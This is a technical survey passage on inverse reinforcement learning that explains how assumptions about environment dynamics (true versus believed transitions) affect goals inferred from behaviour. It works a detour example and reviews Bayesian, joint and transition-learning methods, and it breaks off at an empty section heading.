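# How assumptions about environment dynamics affect goals inferred from behaviour

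## Inferring goals from behaviour when the dynamics are uncertain

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records the choices of an agent, such as a driver or a person showing a robot how to clear a table, and looks for a *reward function*, a numerical representation of the agent's goals, under which those choices make sense. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from rewards that a programmer supplies and finds good behaviour. Economists work on nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and psychologists study how people solve it whenever they guess what someone is trying to do.

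An observer who is uncertain about the dynamics cannot infer goals from behaviour alone. Suppose a person crossing a floor of square cells walks round a cell on the shortest route. They may dislike the cell, perhaps because it is wet or a dog sleeps there, or they may have been willing to cross it but found it blocked. Both explanations fit the same path. The detour is good evidence of dislike if the observer knows that the cell is open, but no evidence of dislike if the observer knows that it is blocked. An observer who does not know whether the cell is open must rely on a *prior*, a probability assigned before seeing the behaviour.

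The two explanations predict different behaviour once the obstacle is removed. A person whom it had stopped will walk through the cell, while a person who dislikes the cell will keep walking round it. Such predictions are a large part of why people infer rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that historical data hardly show what a lower tax would do. Economists there inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Inferring preferences requires assumptions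 about what people expected their choices to lead to, because a driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it or may know that it is closed.

### Rewards, policies and dynamics

The usual formal setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states s (here, where the walker stands), a set of actions a, a reward function R(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition function T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. *Dynamics* means this transition function. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

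A perfect maximiser would almost always have one best action in each state and would take it every time. Real people don't, and a theory that allowed no slips would have to throw out a reward function at the first one. Most work therefore assumes an agent who is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected value. Three equations define the version used here:

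Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ<sub>a</sub> exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. V(s), the value of being in state s, is a smoothed maximum of Q(s,a) over the available actions. The difference between Q and V determines the policy. Because Q and V are each defined in terms of the other, a computer starts from any guess at V, calculates Q, recalculates V and repeats, which always converges to the same solution. A more general version divides Q by a "temperature" that sets how random the agent's choices are. Fixing the temperature at 1 loses no generality, because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature.

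With two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other are the exponential of the difference in their Q-values, so an action whose Q-value is higher by log 9, about 2.2, is nine times as likely to be chosen. Suppose the Q-value of going through an open, harmless cell is 2.2 higher than that of going round it. The walker then takes the detour with probability 0.1. If a dislike of the cell lowers the Q-value of going through by 4.4, the detour's probability becomes 0.9. An obstacle changes T rather than the reward function, so a step towards the cell leaves the walker in place with the trip still to make. If the lost time also lowers the Q-value of going through by 4.4, the Q-values are the same as under dislike, and so is the policy.

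According to Rawat and Rust, economists and machine-learning researchers derived this softmax rule, in which choice probabilities are proportional to exponentials, from different assumptions. Economists assume that the agent is optimal but that the observer sees only part of what the agent sees. The unseen part acts as a random shock to the value of each option, and shocks that follow an extreme value distribution produce exactly these probabilities. Machine-learning researchers instead add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, but the resulting mathematics is nearly the same.

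### Bayesian inference over rewards

Even with known dynamics, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), illustrate this with an agent moving among four states, whose behaviour makes equal sense if the prize lies in any one of three of them. Their remedy is to keep a whole probability distribution over reward functions, and to update it by Bayes' theorem:

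P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior over rewards. P(behaviour | R), the *likelihood*, is the probability that an agent with reward function R would have acted as observed. It is calculated using the Boltzmann-rational model. The product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled to sum to one, is the *posterior*.

Ramachandran and Amir discuss which reward priors suit different problems. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. A Laplace or Gaussian prior suits a world where most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits a task with a few goal states and little reward elsewhere. To compute the posterior, they wrote a sampler that draws reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were much closer to the true rewards than those of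 the earlier algorithm they compared it with.

Their likelihood matches the equations above except that it uses the ordinary maximum over actions where V uses a smoothed one. The two maxima differ by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 0.7 per state when there are two actions. They make a more consequential assumption when they define the task as learning the reward function "given the dynamics of the system", with a prior over R and none over T. They recognised this limitation, and one of the two open questions that close the paper is how well an inferred reward would hold up if the actor's transition function differed from the learner's.

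Most later work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning tried to make it faster. The original sampler has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which limits it to small environments. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, split the sampling across several processors and inferred the number of kinds of expert from the data, but still used a 10×10 grid with given transitions. The single-processor sampler sorted every trajectory correctly when there were two kinds of expert, but often confused them when there were three, because the objects were placed where experts with different preferences took overlapping paths.

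Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got Bayesian IRL to work from the raw pixels of two Atari games. Their method, QVIRL, fits a distribution over Q-values first and then recovers the rewards in a single step:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> T(s'|s,a) max<sub>a'</sub> Q(s',a')

On 100 random 8×8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, against 52% for an earlier fast method. In those tests, however, the program was given the exact dynamics, and the equation shows that the inferred reward depends on them. If T changes while the Q-values stay fixed, the behaviour fits as well as before, but the reward changes by γ times the change in the expected value of the next state. In the continuous worlds, where the program has no transition table, Bajgar and colleagues use one observed next state in place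 of the average over possible next states. This substitution is exact if the world is deterministic and rough otherwise, and it still assumes that the agent plans with the dynamics that produced the data.

Uncertainty about the dynamics does not affect the inference when a decision has no next state. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to infer what a language model's training has taught it to favour, and treats each reply to a prompt as such a decision. There is then no T, and Q equals the reward. This simplification is reasonable for single replies of 20 tokens (word fragments), but not for an agent whose early steps determine what it can do later.

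### Inverse planning in cognitive science

Psychologists arrived at the same calculation by a different route, and their version included obstacles from the start. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants watched a coloured circle travel to another object along a curved path. One group saw the circle pass over an obstacle, while the other saw it take the same curve with nothing in the way. The experimenters then moved the obstacle aside and showed both groups a straight path and the old curved one. Infants from the obstacle group looked longer at the curved path, a standard sign of surprise, as though they had expected the circle to go straight once the way was clear. The other infants looked equally at both. In a related study, an adult switched on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do it with her hands free copied her method, but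 few did so if a blanket had kept her hands occupied.

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed that a Bayesian model reproduces the pattern with the circle. When an obstacle explains the curve, the model infers the simple goal of reaching the object. Without an obstacle, it gives more weight to the complicated goal of reaching the object through a particular point. They called the method *inverse planning*, by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics.

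*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports a fuller test. Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move through a simple maze, 17 squares by 9, with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall rose from the bottom edge, solid in some displays and with a gap in others. The animation paused at chosen moments, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The important comparison is between displays with the same path but different walls. An alien that went around a solid wall could have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants who saw the same path rated B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

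The best model, which allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally, correlated 0.97 with people's average ratings. That result is not decisive, because a crude rule based only on the latest move correlated 0.96. Displays designed to distinguish the model from the rule gave better evidence. In these displays, the latest moves were equally consistent with A and B, and only the earlier choice to go round the gap favoured A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the crude rule predicted about equal ratings. So people use the layout of the world when they infer goals, at least in small mazes with visible walls.

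However, participants could see the walls. The experimenters told them that aliens could pass through gaps but not walls, and the model assumed that the alien knew the maze as well as the participants did. The experiment shows that changing the dynamics changes the inferred goal, but it does not establish what an observer should conclude when they cannot see whether there is a gap.

### Whose dynamics?

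When the observer is uncertain, "the dynamics" can mean the *true dynamics*, T, which are how the world responds to actions; the *believed dynamics*, T<sub>A</sub>, which are the transition function the agent plans with; or the observer's model of either. Both of the observer's models may be wrong. A prior over dynamics is always the observer's, and it should be clear whether it is over T or T<sub>A</sub>.

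People's beliefs about dynamics are often mistaken in systematic ways. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of a tennis player who hits the ball into the net and a driver who skids on ice, and cites an older finding that people underestimate inertia. Neither the player nor the driver wanted that outcome, but an observer who assumes they understood the physics will look for a reward function that favours it. In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues found that a standard IRL method could not recover the rewards of agents with mistaken beliefs when it assumed T<sub>A</sub> = T, but could when it used an estimate of those beliefs. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The dynamics they estimated from the players' actions explained those actions better than the game's real physics did. To make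 this estimate, they needed tasks whose rewards they already knew, which are unavailable in most goal inference.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the general problem with R, T<sub>A</sub> and T all unknown. They remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet studied how robust IRL is to a wrong transition model, nine years after Ramachandran and Amir had raised the question. Leaving aside the starting state, the likelihood of a recorded sequence of states and actions is

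P(data | R, T<sub>A</sub>, T) = Π<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>; R, T<sub>A</sub>) × T(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

The agent's choices therefore depend on the believed dynamics, since T<sub>A</sub> belongs in the planning equation for Q. The next states the observer sees depend on the true dynamics.

When T is known, the next-state terms are the same for every candidate reward function and cancel from the posterior, as Bajgar and colleagues point out. It would be a mistake to conclude that the dynamics have cancelled too, because they are still inside π. When the dynamics are unknown, the observer has to average over them:

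P(R | data) ∝ P(R) ∬ [Π<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>; R, T<sub>A</sub>)] [Π<sub>t</sub> T(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)] p(T, T<sub>A</sub>) dT dT<sub>A</sub>

Here p(T, T<sub>A</sub>) is the observer's joint prior over the true and believed dynamics, assumed to be independent of R. If the prior treats T and T<sub>A</sub> as unrelated, the integral over T is a constant, and the observer learns nothing about the agent's goals from how the world responds. If the prior makes them equal, every observed transition is also evidence about the dynamics the agent used to plan, and so about R.

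*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) takes an intermediate position. It uses a prior over the dynamics the expert believes in, with an adjustable parameter for how accurate the observer assumes those beliefs are. It constrains beliefs because a change in either reward or beliefs can have the same effect on Q, the long-term value the expert expects from an action. An expert may choose an action because its results are valuable or because the expert is too optimistic about what the results will be. Without a constraint on beliefs, the observer cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct.

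### The detour example

Suppose the walker dislikes the cell with probability 0.5 and, independently, the cell is blocked with probability b. The walker knows whether the cell is blocked, so believed and true dynamics agree. The observer doesn't know, and b is the observer's prior. The walker detours with probability 0.9 if they dislike the cell, it is blocked, or both, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Disliking a blocked cell doesn't make a detour more likely, because the walker can't enter the cell anyway.

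Now the observer sees one detour. If the walker dislikes the cell, the probability of a detour is 0.9 whatever the state of the cell. If the walker doesn't mind it, the probability is 0.9 when the cell is blocked and 0.1 when it is open, which averages to

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

By Bayes' theorem,

P(disliked | one detour) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.8b)) = 0.9 / (1 + 0.8b)

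An observer who is certain that the cell is open (b = 0) assigns probability 0.90 to the walker disliking it. One who is certain that it is blocked (b = 1) stays at the prior of 0.50. Observers with b = 0.2 and b = 0.5 arrive at 0.78 and 0.64, respectively. All four have the same data, the same model of the walker and the same prior about dislike, and differ only in how likely they think it is that the cell is blocked.

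The next-state term cancelled out of this calculation because the walker's steps along the roundabout route would have landed on the same cells whether or not the avoided cell was open. The term would have mattered if the walker had headed for the avoided cell. An observer who saw the walker get through would know that the cell was open and would put the probability of dislike at 0.10, while one who saw the walker stopped would put it back at 0.50.

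Because the walker is assumed to be well informed, b can serve as a prior over both the true dynamics and the dynamics the walker believes in. Without that assumption, b has to be the probability that the walker *thinks* the cell is blocked, because someone who wrongly believes there is a barrier will still go round it. An observer who inspects the floor and finds it clear therefore has not shown that b is zero. Under either interpretation, the observer needs a way to handle b. Proposals include counting observed transitions, using flat, sparse, hierarchical or obstacle-informed priors, and not choosing a single value of b.

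## The case for learning the dynamics from observed transitions

The obvious way to deal with b is to observe what happens when someone acts instead of guessing. Each step produces a next state, and a record of next states is evidence about the dynamics whatever the observer's prior. Suppose the walker in the detour example crosses the same floor ten times, goes round the cell on nine trips, and on the other trip slips and walks straight through it. The observer now knows that the cell is open, and given an open cell, this record is 9<sup>8</sup> (about 43 million) times as probable if the walker dislikes the cell as if they don't mind it. Observers who started with b = 0.2 and b = 0.5 now agree, because the one trip through the cell has made b irrelevant.

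Two kinds of method build on this idea. A *two-stage* method estimates the dynamics from the transitions, then treats that estimate as known when inferring the reward function. A *joint* method estimates the dynamics and the reward function together, because the agent's choices also carry information about the dynamics, or at least about the agent's beliefs about them.

### Estimating the dynamics first

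When there are finitely many states, the first stage is a matter of counting. If N(s,a,s') is the number of times that action a in state s led to state s', the estimate is

T<sub>count</sub>(s'|s,a) = (N(s,a,s') + δ) / Σ<sub>x</sub> (N(s,a,x) + δ)

where x runs over all the states. The small constant δ, which is equivalent to a symmetric Dirichlet prior, keeps the fraction defined when the counts are zero. In worlds too large to tabulate, programmers fit a neural network that predicts the next state. The second stage then runs an ordinary IRL method with the estimate in place of T.

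Estimating the dynamics before inferring the reward has several advantages. An observer can check the estimated dynamics against held-out transitions, but cannot check an inferred reward this way because the record does not contain rewards. The transitions can come from other agents, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. A wrong assumption about the agent's goals also cannot bias the estimated dynamics, because the first stage ignores goals. If the agent understands the dynamics correctly, an assumption economists call rational expectations, and the observer has enough transitions of the right kind, then the true, believed and estimated dynamics coincide. The problem then reduces to IRL with known dynamics.

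Problems arise when the second stage treats the estimated dynamics as correct. If the estimate wrongly includes a short cut, a simulated planner will use it. The real agent did not, so the inferred reward function has to make something along the short cut unattractive, which wrongly attributes a dislike to the agent. Wei and colleagues point out that replacing the true dynamics with an estimate distorts the quantity the second stage maximises, and that the distortion grows with the error in the dynamics and the size of the estimated values. Recent two-stage methods therefore penalise plans that enter regions with little data, although someone has to choose the size of the penalty and a way to identify those regions.

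In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) tried to infer rewards without first estimating the dynamics. Earlier work on the Bayesian models they extended had suggested adding a prior over the dynamics. Their method relies instead on the relation between consecutive steps of the agent's own path, where the value of one step should on average equal its reward plus the discounted value of the next. For any candidate reward, a least-squares fit to these steps gives Q-values without a transition table. The program then searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. In blackjack and the other tests, the method outperformed most of the methods it was compared with, even though those methods were given the dynamics.

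But this method still needs an assumption about the transitions nobody observed. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features and assumes that Q-values are weighted sums of those features. If every pair has its own feature, an action the agent never took adds a row of zeros to a matrix that the program must invert, and the calculation fails. The calculation succeeds with broader features because the program then assumes that the untried action resembles actions the agent did take. This assumption acts as a prior over the dynamics, but it is harder to inspect because it isn't stated as one.

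### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

A two-stage method wastes evidence by ignoring the agent's choices when it estimates the dynamics, because a detour is informative about the floor as well as the walker. With b = 0.2, a single detour raises the probability that the cell is blocked from 0.20 to 0.31 and the probability of dislike from 0.50 to 0.78. Counting observed transitions would leave the probability that the cell is blocked at 0.20, since nobody has stepped towards the cell. The agent's choices are also the only evidence in the record about any false beliefs it holds.

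Herman and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and built a method on it called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). SERD has separate parameters for the reward function, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics. The reward parameters are weights on features such as the brightness of a map square. All three sets of parameters enter one likelihood, the product of choice probabilities and next-state probabilities given earlier for the case where R, T<sub>A</sub> and T are all unknown. SERD adjusts all three sets together to maximise the probability of the recorded behaviour.

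To know which way to adjust a parameter, the program needs the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to it. Write ∂ for that slope. Each recorded step contributes

∂ log π(a|s) + ∂ log T(s'|s,a)

The second term involves only the true dynamics and is easy to calculate. The first is harder, because the policy depends on Q, and Q depends on everything the agent expects to happen later. For a Boltzmann-rational agent it becomes

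∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ<sub>a'</sub> π(a'|s) ∂Q(s,a')

so a change makes the observed action more probable if it raises that action's Q-value by more than it raises the average over all the actions available. The slope of Q itself has three parts:

∂Q(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> ∂T<sub>A</sub>(s'|s,a) V(s') + γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> T<sub>A</sub>(s'|s,a) Σ<sub>a'</sub> π(a'|s') ∂Q(s',a')

The first part is the direct effect on the immediate reward. The middle part is the effect of changing where the agent expects the action to lead, which matters more when the next states differ more in value. The last part carries both effects back from later steps. Since ∂Q appears on both sides, the program solves the equation by repeated substitution. Herman and colleagues proved that this always converges to the same answer. The algorithm starts from a simple estimate based on transition counts. In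 each round, it solves for Q, derives the policy, solves for the slopes and takes a small step uphill, and it repeats this until the parameters settle.

The equation for ∂Q also shows where the ambiguity between reward and beliefs enters. The program can raise the Q-value of an observed action by increasing its reward or by shifting T<sub>A</sub> towards better next states, and the choice term does not distinguish between the two.

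Herman and colleagues tested SERD on simulated journeys across a satellite photograph divided into squares. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and veered to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3, and otherwise the traveller ended up in one of the other possible squares at random. The simulated expert's reward favoured the goal and bright squares (mostly roads), and it had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer, more reliable routes. One of the two rival methods used the same softmax model of choice but kept the transition model estimated from counts, making it a two-stage method. SERD gave fresh demonstrations a higher probability than either rival did, and its transition model and policy were closer to the true ones. The difference in probability was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations,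 or with more than twelve when the learned reward and dynamics were transferred to a second photograph.

These results show that choices can improve an estimate of the dynamics when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence that the method finds the right goal, because none of the reported scores compares the estimated reward with the true one. The set-up also made the task easier. The expert knew the true dynamics and the program assumed this, so the same transition parameters had to fit both the choices and the next states. All forest squares shared one transition model for each direction, so what happened in one forest square informed the estimates for all the others. The reward had only two weights for the whole map, so the program could not compensate for a mistake about one square by giving that square its own reward.

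In the detour example there is no such help. A detour is equally probable whether the walker dislikes the cell, finds it blocked or both, so maximising the likelihood does not favour any of these explanations.

Reddy and colleagues had a more extreme form of the same problem, even though they knew the rewards. If the demonstrations cover only one task, the best-fitting beliefs may be that every action leads straight to the best possible state, since any behaviour then looks sensible. They countered this by using several tasks and by allowing only next states that the person could really have reached. Their algorithm can in principle also run with unknown rewards, but they found that not knowing the rewards usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

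### How accurate to assume the agent's beliefs are

Wei and colleagues keep the joint method but discourage beliefs that fit the observed transitions badly. Let T̂ be a candidate for the expert's believed dynamics. Their prior is

P(R, T̂) ∝ exp(λ Σ log T̂(s'|s,a))

where the sum runs over all the transitions in the record. The parameter λ says how accurate the observer takes the expert's model of the world to be. The program then looks for the reward and beliefs that maximise the average, over recorded steps, of

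log π(a|s; R, T̂) + λ log T̂(s'|s,a)

The value of λ can greatly change how much a single transition counts as evidence. Suppose someone walks through the cell, and the observer considers whether an agent believes that a step into the cell succeeds with probability 0.99 or 0.01. With λ = 1, this transition favours the first belief by 99 to 1. With λ = 0.5 the odds are about 10 to 1, and with λ = 10 they are about 10<sup>20</sup> to 1. With λ = 0.001 the odds are almost even, so the observer will readily attribute to the agent a belief that the evidence contradicts.

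Wei and colleagues tried three of these values in a 5×5 gridworld where moves always succeed and an expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. They gave each program 100 trajectories of 50 steps. A fourth program first fitted the dynamics to the transitions, then held them fixed.

| Program | Where it placed high reward | Impossible (diagonal) moves in its model |
|---|---|---|
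| Joint, λ = 10 | Only near the goal | Fewest |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | Only near the goal | More than with λ = 10 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | Also on squares much further away | Many, mostly pointing towards the goal |
| Two-stage | Also on squares much further away | Many, in no particular direction |

All four put the highest reward in the correct corner, so any of them was enough to identify where the expert was heading. Their estimates of how much the expert valued the other squares differed.

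The impossible moves point towards the goal because of how the program fits the expert's actions. Without the transition term, it makes those actions more probable by raising the expected value of the states they lead to and lowering the expected value of the states that other actions lead to. The expert's actions already head for the goal, so the easiest way to raise their value further is to assume that the expert believes they move diagonally towards it. With λ = 0.001, the recorded transitions have too little weight to prevent this. The two-stage program fitted the dynamics without using the expert's choices, so its diagonal moves are probably errors in places where it had little data.

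A large λ makes the model closely fit the observed transitions, but it doesn't constrain the model where there are none. There, the rest of the objective favours dynamics under which the learner's own plans turn out badly. Wei and colleagues regard this as a merit, since a robot whose model predicts bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions will stick to familiar ones. It is less clearly a merit for inferring goals. In the detour example, a pessimistic model would tend to treat the untried step as blocked, and would therefore explain the detour without inferring any dislike.

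Wei and colleagues also tested the method on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to make jointed figures run and hop. Each program received ten expert trajectories and a separate, larger set of transitions that included less skilled behaviour. The two versions of the method beat competing methods' published results in six of nine settings and came very close in two more. They did clearly worse in the ninth, and the researchers suggest this was because the separate data covered too little of the expert's behaviour. The scores measure how well the figures moved, not whether the inferred reward was the expert's.

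This is arguably not a prior, because a prior should state what the observer thinks before seeing the data, and this one is built from the data and grows stronger with every recorded transition. It is more accurate to call λ a weight on the transition data. Each transition still counts only once, through the prior, because Wei and colleagues leave the true next-state probabilities out of the likelihood, as these do not depend on what the program is estimating. With λ = 1, the result is the ordinary likelihood for an agent whose beliefs match the true dynamics. With λ = 0, the transitions provide no information about what the agent believes. With λ = 10, the 5,000 or so steps in the gridworld count as though there were 50,000.

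Wei and colleagues say that λ = 0.001 corresponds roughly to the method of Herman and colleagues. On this reading, the comparison is fair for the general form of SERD, in which believed and true dynamics have separate parameters and the transitions inform only the true ones. It does not fit the satellite experiments, where the two sets of parameters were equal and the transitions therefore had a weight of 1.

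If the agent never took action a in state s, the sum contains no term for that pair, so every possible T̂(·|s,a) gets the same prior probability whatever the data weight λ. An observer who has seen one detour and no step towards the cell will therefore report 0.78 with b = 0.2 and 0.64 with b = 0.5, whether λ is 0.001 or 10.

### Inferring the dynamics from known goals

If the observer already knows the agent's goals, the ambiguity between reward and beliefs disappears, and the observer can infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that switches from one treatment to another at some threshold, where the two must have equal expected utility. An observer who knows the utilities can solve this equation for the effects the agent thinks the treatments have. In the detour example, an observer who knows that the walker doesn't mind the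 cell, and who starts with b = 0.2, will put the probability that the cell is blocked at 0.69 after a single detour.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, apply this idea to medical records. Doctors rarely give treatments they expect to fail, so records contain little about what those treatments would do. But the fact that doctors avoid a treatment is itself informative if one knows what they are trying to achieve. The method assumes a known reward function and an expert whose every action comes within a margin ε of the best one available. It divides the actions in each state into those the expert took and those the expert did not take, and it accepts only dynamics that satisfy two constraints:

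Q(s,a;T) − Q(s,a';T) ≥ ε, if the expert took a but never took a'

|Q(s,a;T) − Q(s,a'';T)| ≤ ε, if the expert took both a and a''

The first constraint requires avoided actions to be clearly worse than chosen ones, and the second requires the chosen ones to be about equally good. Q(s,a;T) is the value of taking action a in state s under the known reward and the candidate dynamics T, if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

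Many transition functions satisfy both constraints, and Benac and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. Inverse transition learning (ITL) picks the one closest to the count estimate, with δ set to 0.001. The Bayesian version (BITL) takes the Dirichlet posterior defined by the counts and δ, and samples from the part that meets the constraints. Nearly all samples from the full posterior would violate the constraints, so the sampler reflects off the boundary whenever it is about to cross it. It then rejects only 20 to 60% of samples.

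The tests compared these methods with plain counting, an unconstrained Dirichlet posterior, and a version of SERD that is given the reward. They used a 5×5 gridworld in which moves sometimes slip, and ten random worlds of 15 states. "Good choices" in the table is the share of states in which a planner using the learned dynamics picks an action within ε of the best. "Distance" is the total variation between the learned and true dynamics, and lower is better.

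| Method | Good choices, gridworld | Good choices, random worlds | Distance, gridworld | Distance, random worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.37 | 0.43 | 141 | 111 |
| Unconstrained posterior | 0.38 | 0.30 | 160 | 127 |
| SERD with known reward | 0.65 | 0.54 | 138 | 111 |
| ITL | 0.65 | 0.76 | 137 | 102 |
| BITL | 0.78 | 0.75 | 159 | 123 |

In the gridworld, adding the constraints to the posterior roughly doubled the share of good choices, from 0.38 to 0.78, but brought the dynamics hardly any closer to the truth (159 against 160). An observer can infer from behaviour which actions are better than others. Many transition functions give the same ranking, however, and differ in where the actions lead. The ranking may be enough for planning, but finding out whether a cell is blocked requires the transition probabilities themselves. The Bayesian version took about four hours per gridworld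 data set to achieve this improvement in planning, whereas ITL took about a third of a second.

The medical test used records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 transitions among 36 states under four treatment options. In every state, a planner using ITL or BITL chose an action that doctors commonly took. With counting, the planner did so in 52% of states, and with SERD in 56%. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the first constraint forces every avoided treatment to look worse than every chosen one, so any dynamics that satisfy it must score 100%. The estimates for giving intravenous fluid in a state where doctors never gave it are more interesting. Counting makes all next states equally likely. SERD puts all the probability on one next state, which Benac and colleagues call unrealistic. ITL stays close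 to uniform but still ranks the possibilities, which seems a more faithful summary of what the records contain.

The method depends on a known reward, which limits its use for inferring goals. In an appendix, Benac and colleagues relax this assumption and learn the reward and the dynamics together in the gridworld. This barely changes the results. The value of the resulting policy is 115.4, compared with 115.7 when the reward is known, and the share of good choices is 0.73 in both cases. However, a penalty keeps the learned reward close to an initial guess of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and 10 is the true reward at the goal.

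The guess leaves out a set of "soft wall" squares, which the agent can cross at a loss of 5 points each. As with the walker on the floor, an agent that walks round a soft wall may dislike the squares or be unable to enter them. The appendix reports the quality of the dynamics and of the policies, but not whether the program discovered the penalty. The experiment therefore tests planning with a roughly known goal, and leaves open whether joint learning can distinguish a disliked square from a blocked one.

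### The transitions nobody observes

The main objection to relying on transition data is that agents rarely try the actions they avoid. By luck, one of the ten trips at the start of this section included a slip. Whether the walker dislikes the cell or finds it blocked, they step towards it on one trip in ten, so the chance that ten trips contain no such step is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.35. If the walker avoids the cell 99 times in 100, the chance rises to 0.90. The stronger the aversion, the less often the observer sees the transition that would distinguish it from a blocked cell.

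This selection affects the two-stage and joint methods differently. A two-stage method has no transitions to count at the avoided cell, so its estimate there depends entirely on δ or the shape of the model. A joint method can infer something from the avoidance itself, which Herman and colleagues rightly present as an advantage. But it has to decide how much of the avoidance to attribute to reward and how much to dynamics, and without an observed transition that split depends on the prior. The guarantee that Wei and colleagues prove for their method has a related gap. It bounds how far the learner's performance can fall short of the expert's, but the bound grows with C, the largest ratio of how often the learner takes an action in a state to how often the expert does. If the learner takes an action in a state where the expert never takes it, C is infinite and the bound does not limit the shortfall.

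Constraints like those of Benac and colleagues treat an action's absence from the data as evidence that the action is inferior. This inference is valid only if experts avoided the action because it was inferior. According to the appendix, the synthetic data included several samples of every near-optimal action in each covered state, so an absent action really was inferior. In hospital records, a treatment may be absent because it is new, expensive or out of stock. Benac and colleagues count a treatment as avoided if doctors used it in fewer than 5% of the recorded visits to a state. If a shortage keeps use below that threshold, the method will infer that the treatment works badly.

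An observer can sometimes get the missing transitions from other sources. Other people may cross the cell, or the observer can walk over and push against it. In the MuJoCo tests, the separate set of transitions served this purpose. Such data are good evidence about T, and they are enough if the agent knows the floor as well as the observer now does. They don't help if the agent wrongly believes that the cell is blocked and never goes near enough to find out. A large λ would make the inference worse in that case, because the program would treat the agent as believing what the other walkers have shown to be true.

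Another remedy is to change the environment and watch the same agent again, for instance after visibly clearing the cell. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program first collects demonstrations under each of the available dynamics to get a reliable first estimate of the reward. It then chooses the dynamics under which the next demonstration should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to find a reward that still holds when the dynamics change. They also prove that the number of demonstrations required does not grow with the number of available dynamics.

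A result in *Math for AI safety* shows that, under certain regularity conditions, an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that matter to its goals, and the error vanishes as the agent approaches optimality. But this takes a wide variety of behaviour, because the agent has to respond well to every local change an experimenter could make to its environment. The observer also has to know the agent's utility function from the start. Most real records, such as a driver's past routes or a hospital's files, contain only past behaviour. For such data, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent guided by a model of the world might do in an environment where nobody has watched it. If an action is missing from the records, the observer has to use another source for its dynamics.

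## The case for flat and sparse priors

The simplest other source is a generic prior, which is the same for a floor, a maze or a hospital ward. An observer who knows nothing about the floor can use one without a map or an expert, and can update it by counting observed transitions. Generic priors also make studies easier to compare, since two research groups can use the same one and neither can tune it to its own test. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes the uniform version as a common choice when there is no prior knowledge.

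### Updating by counting

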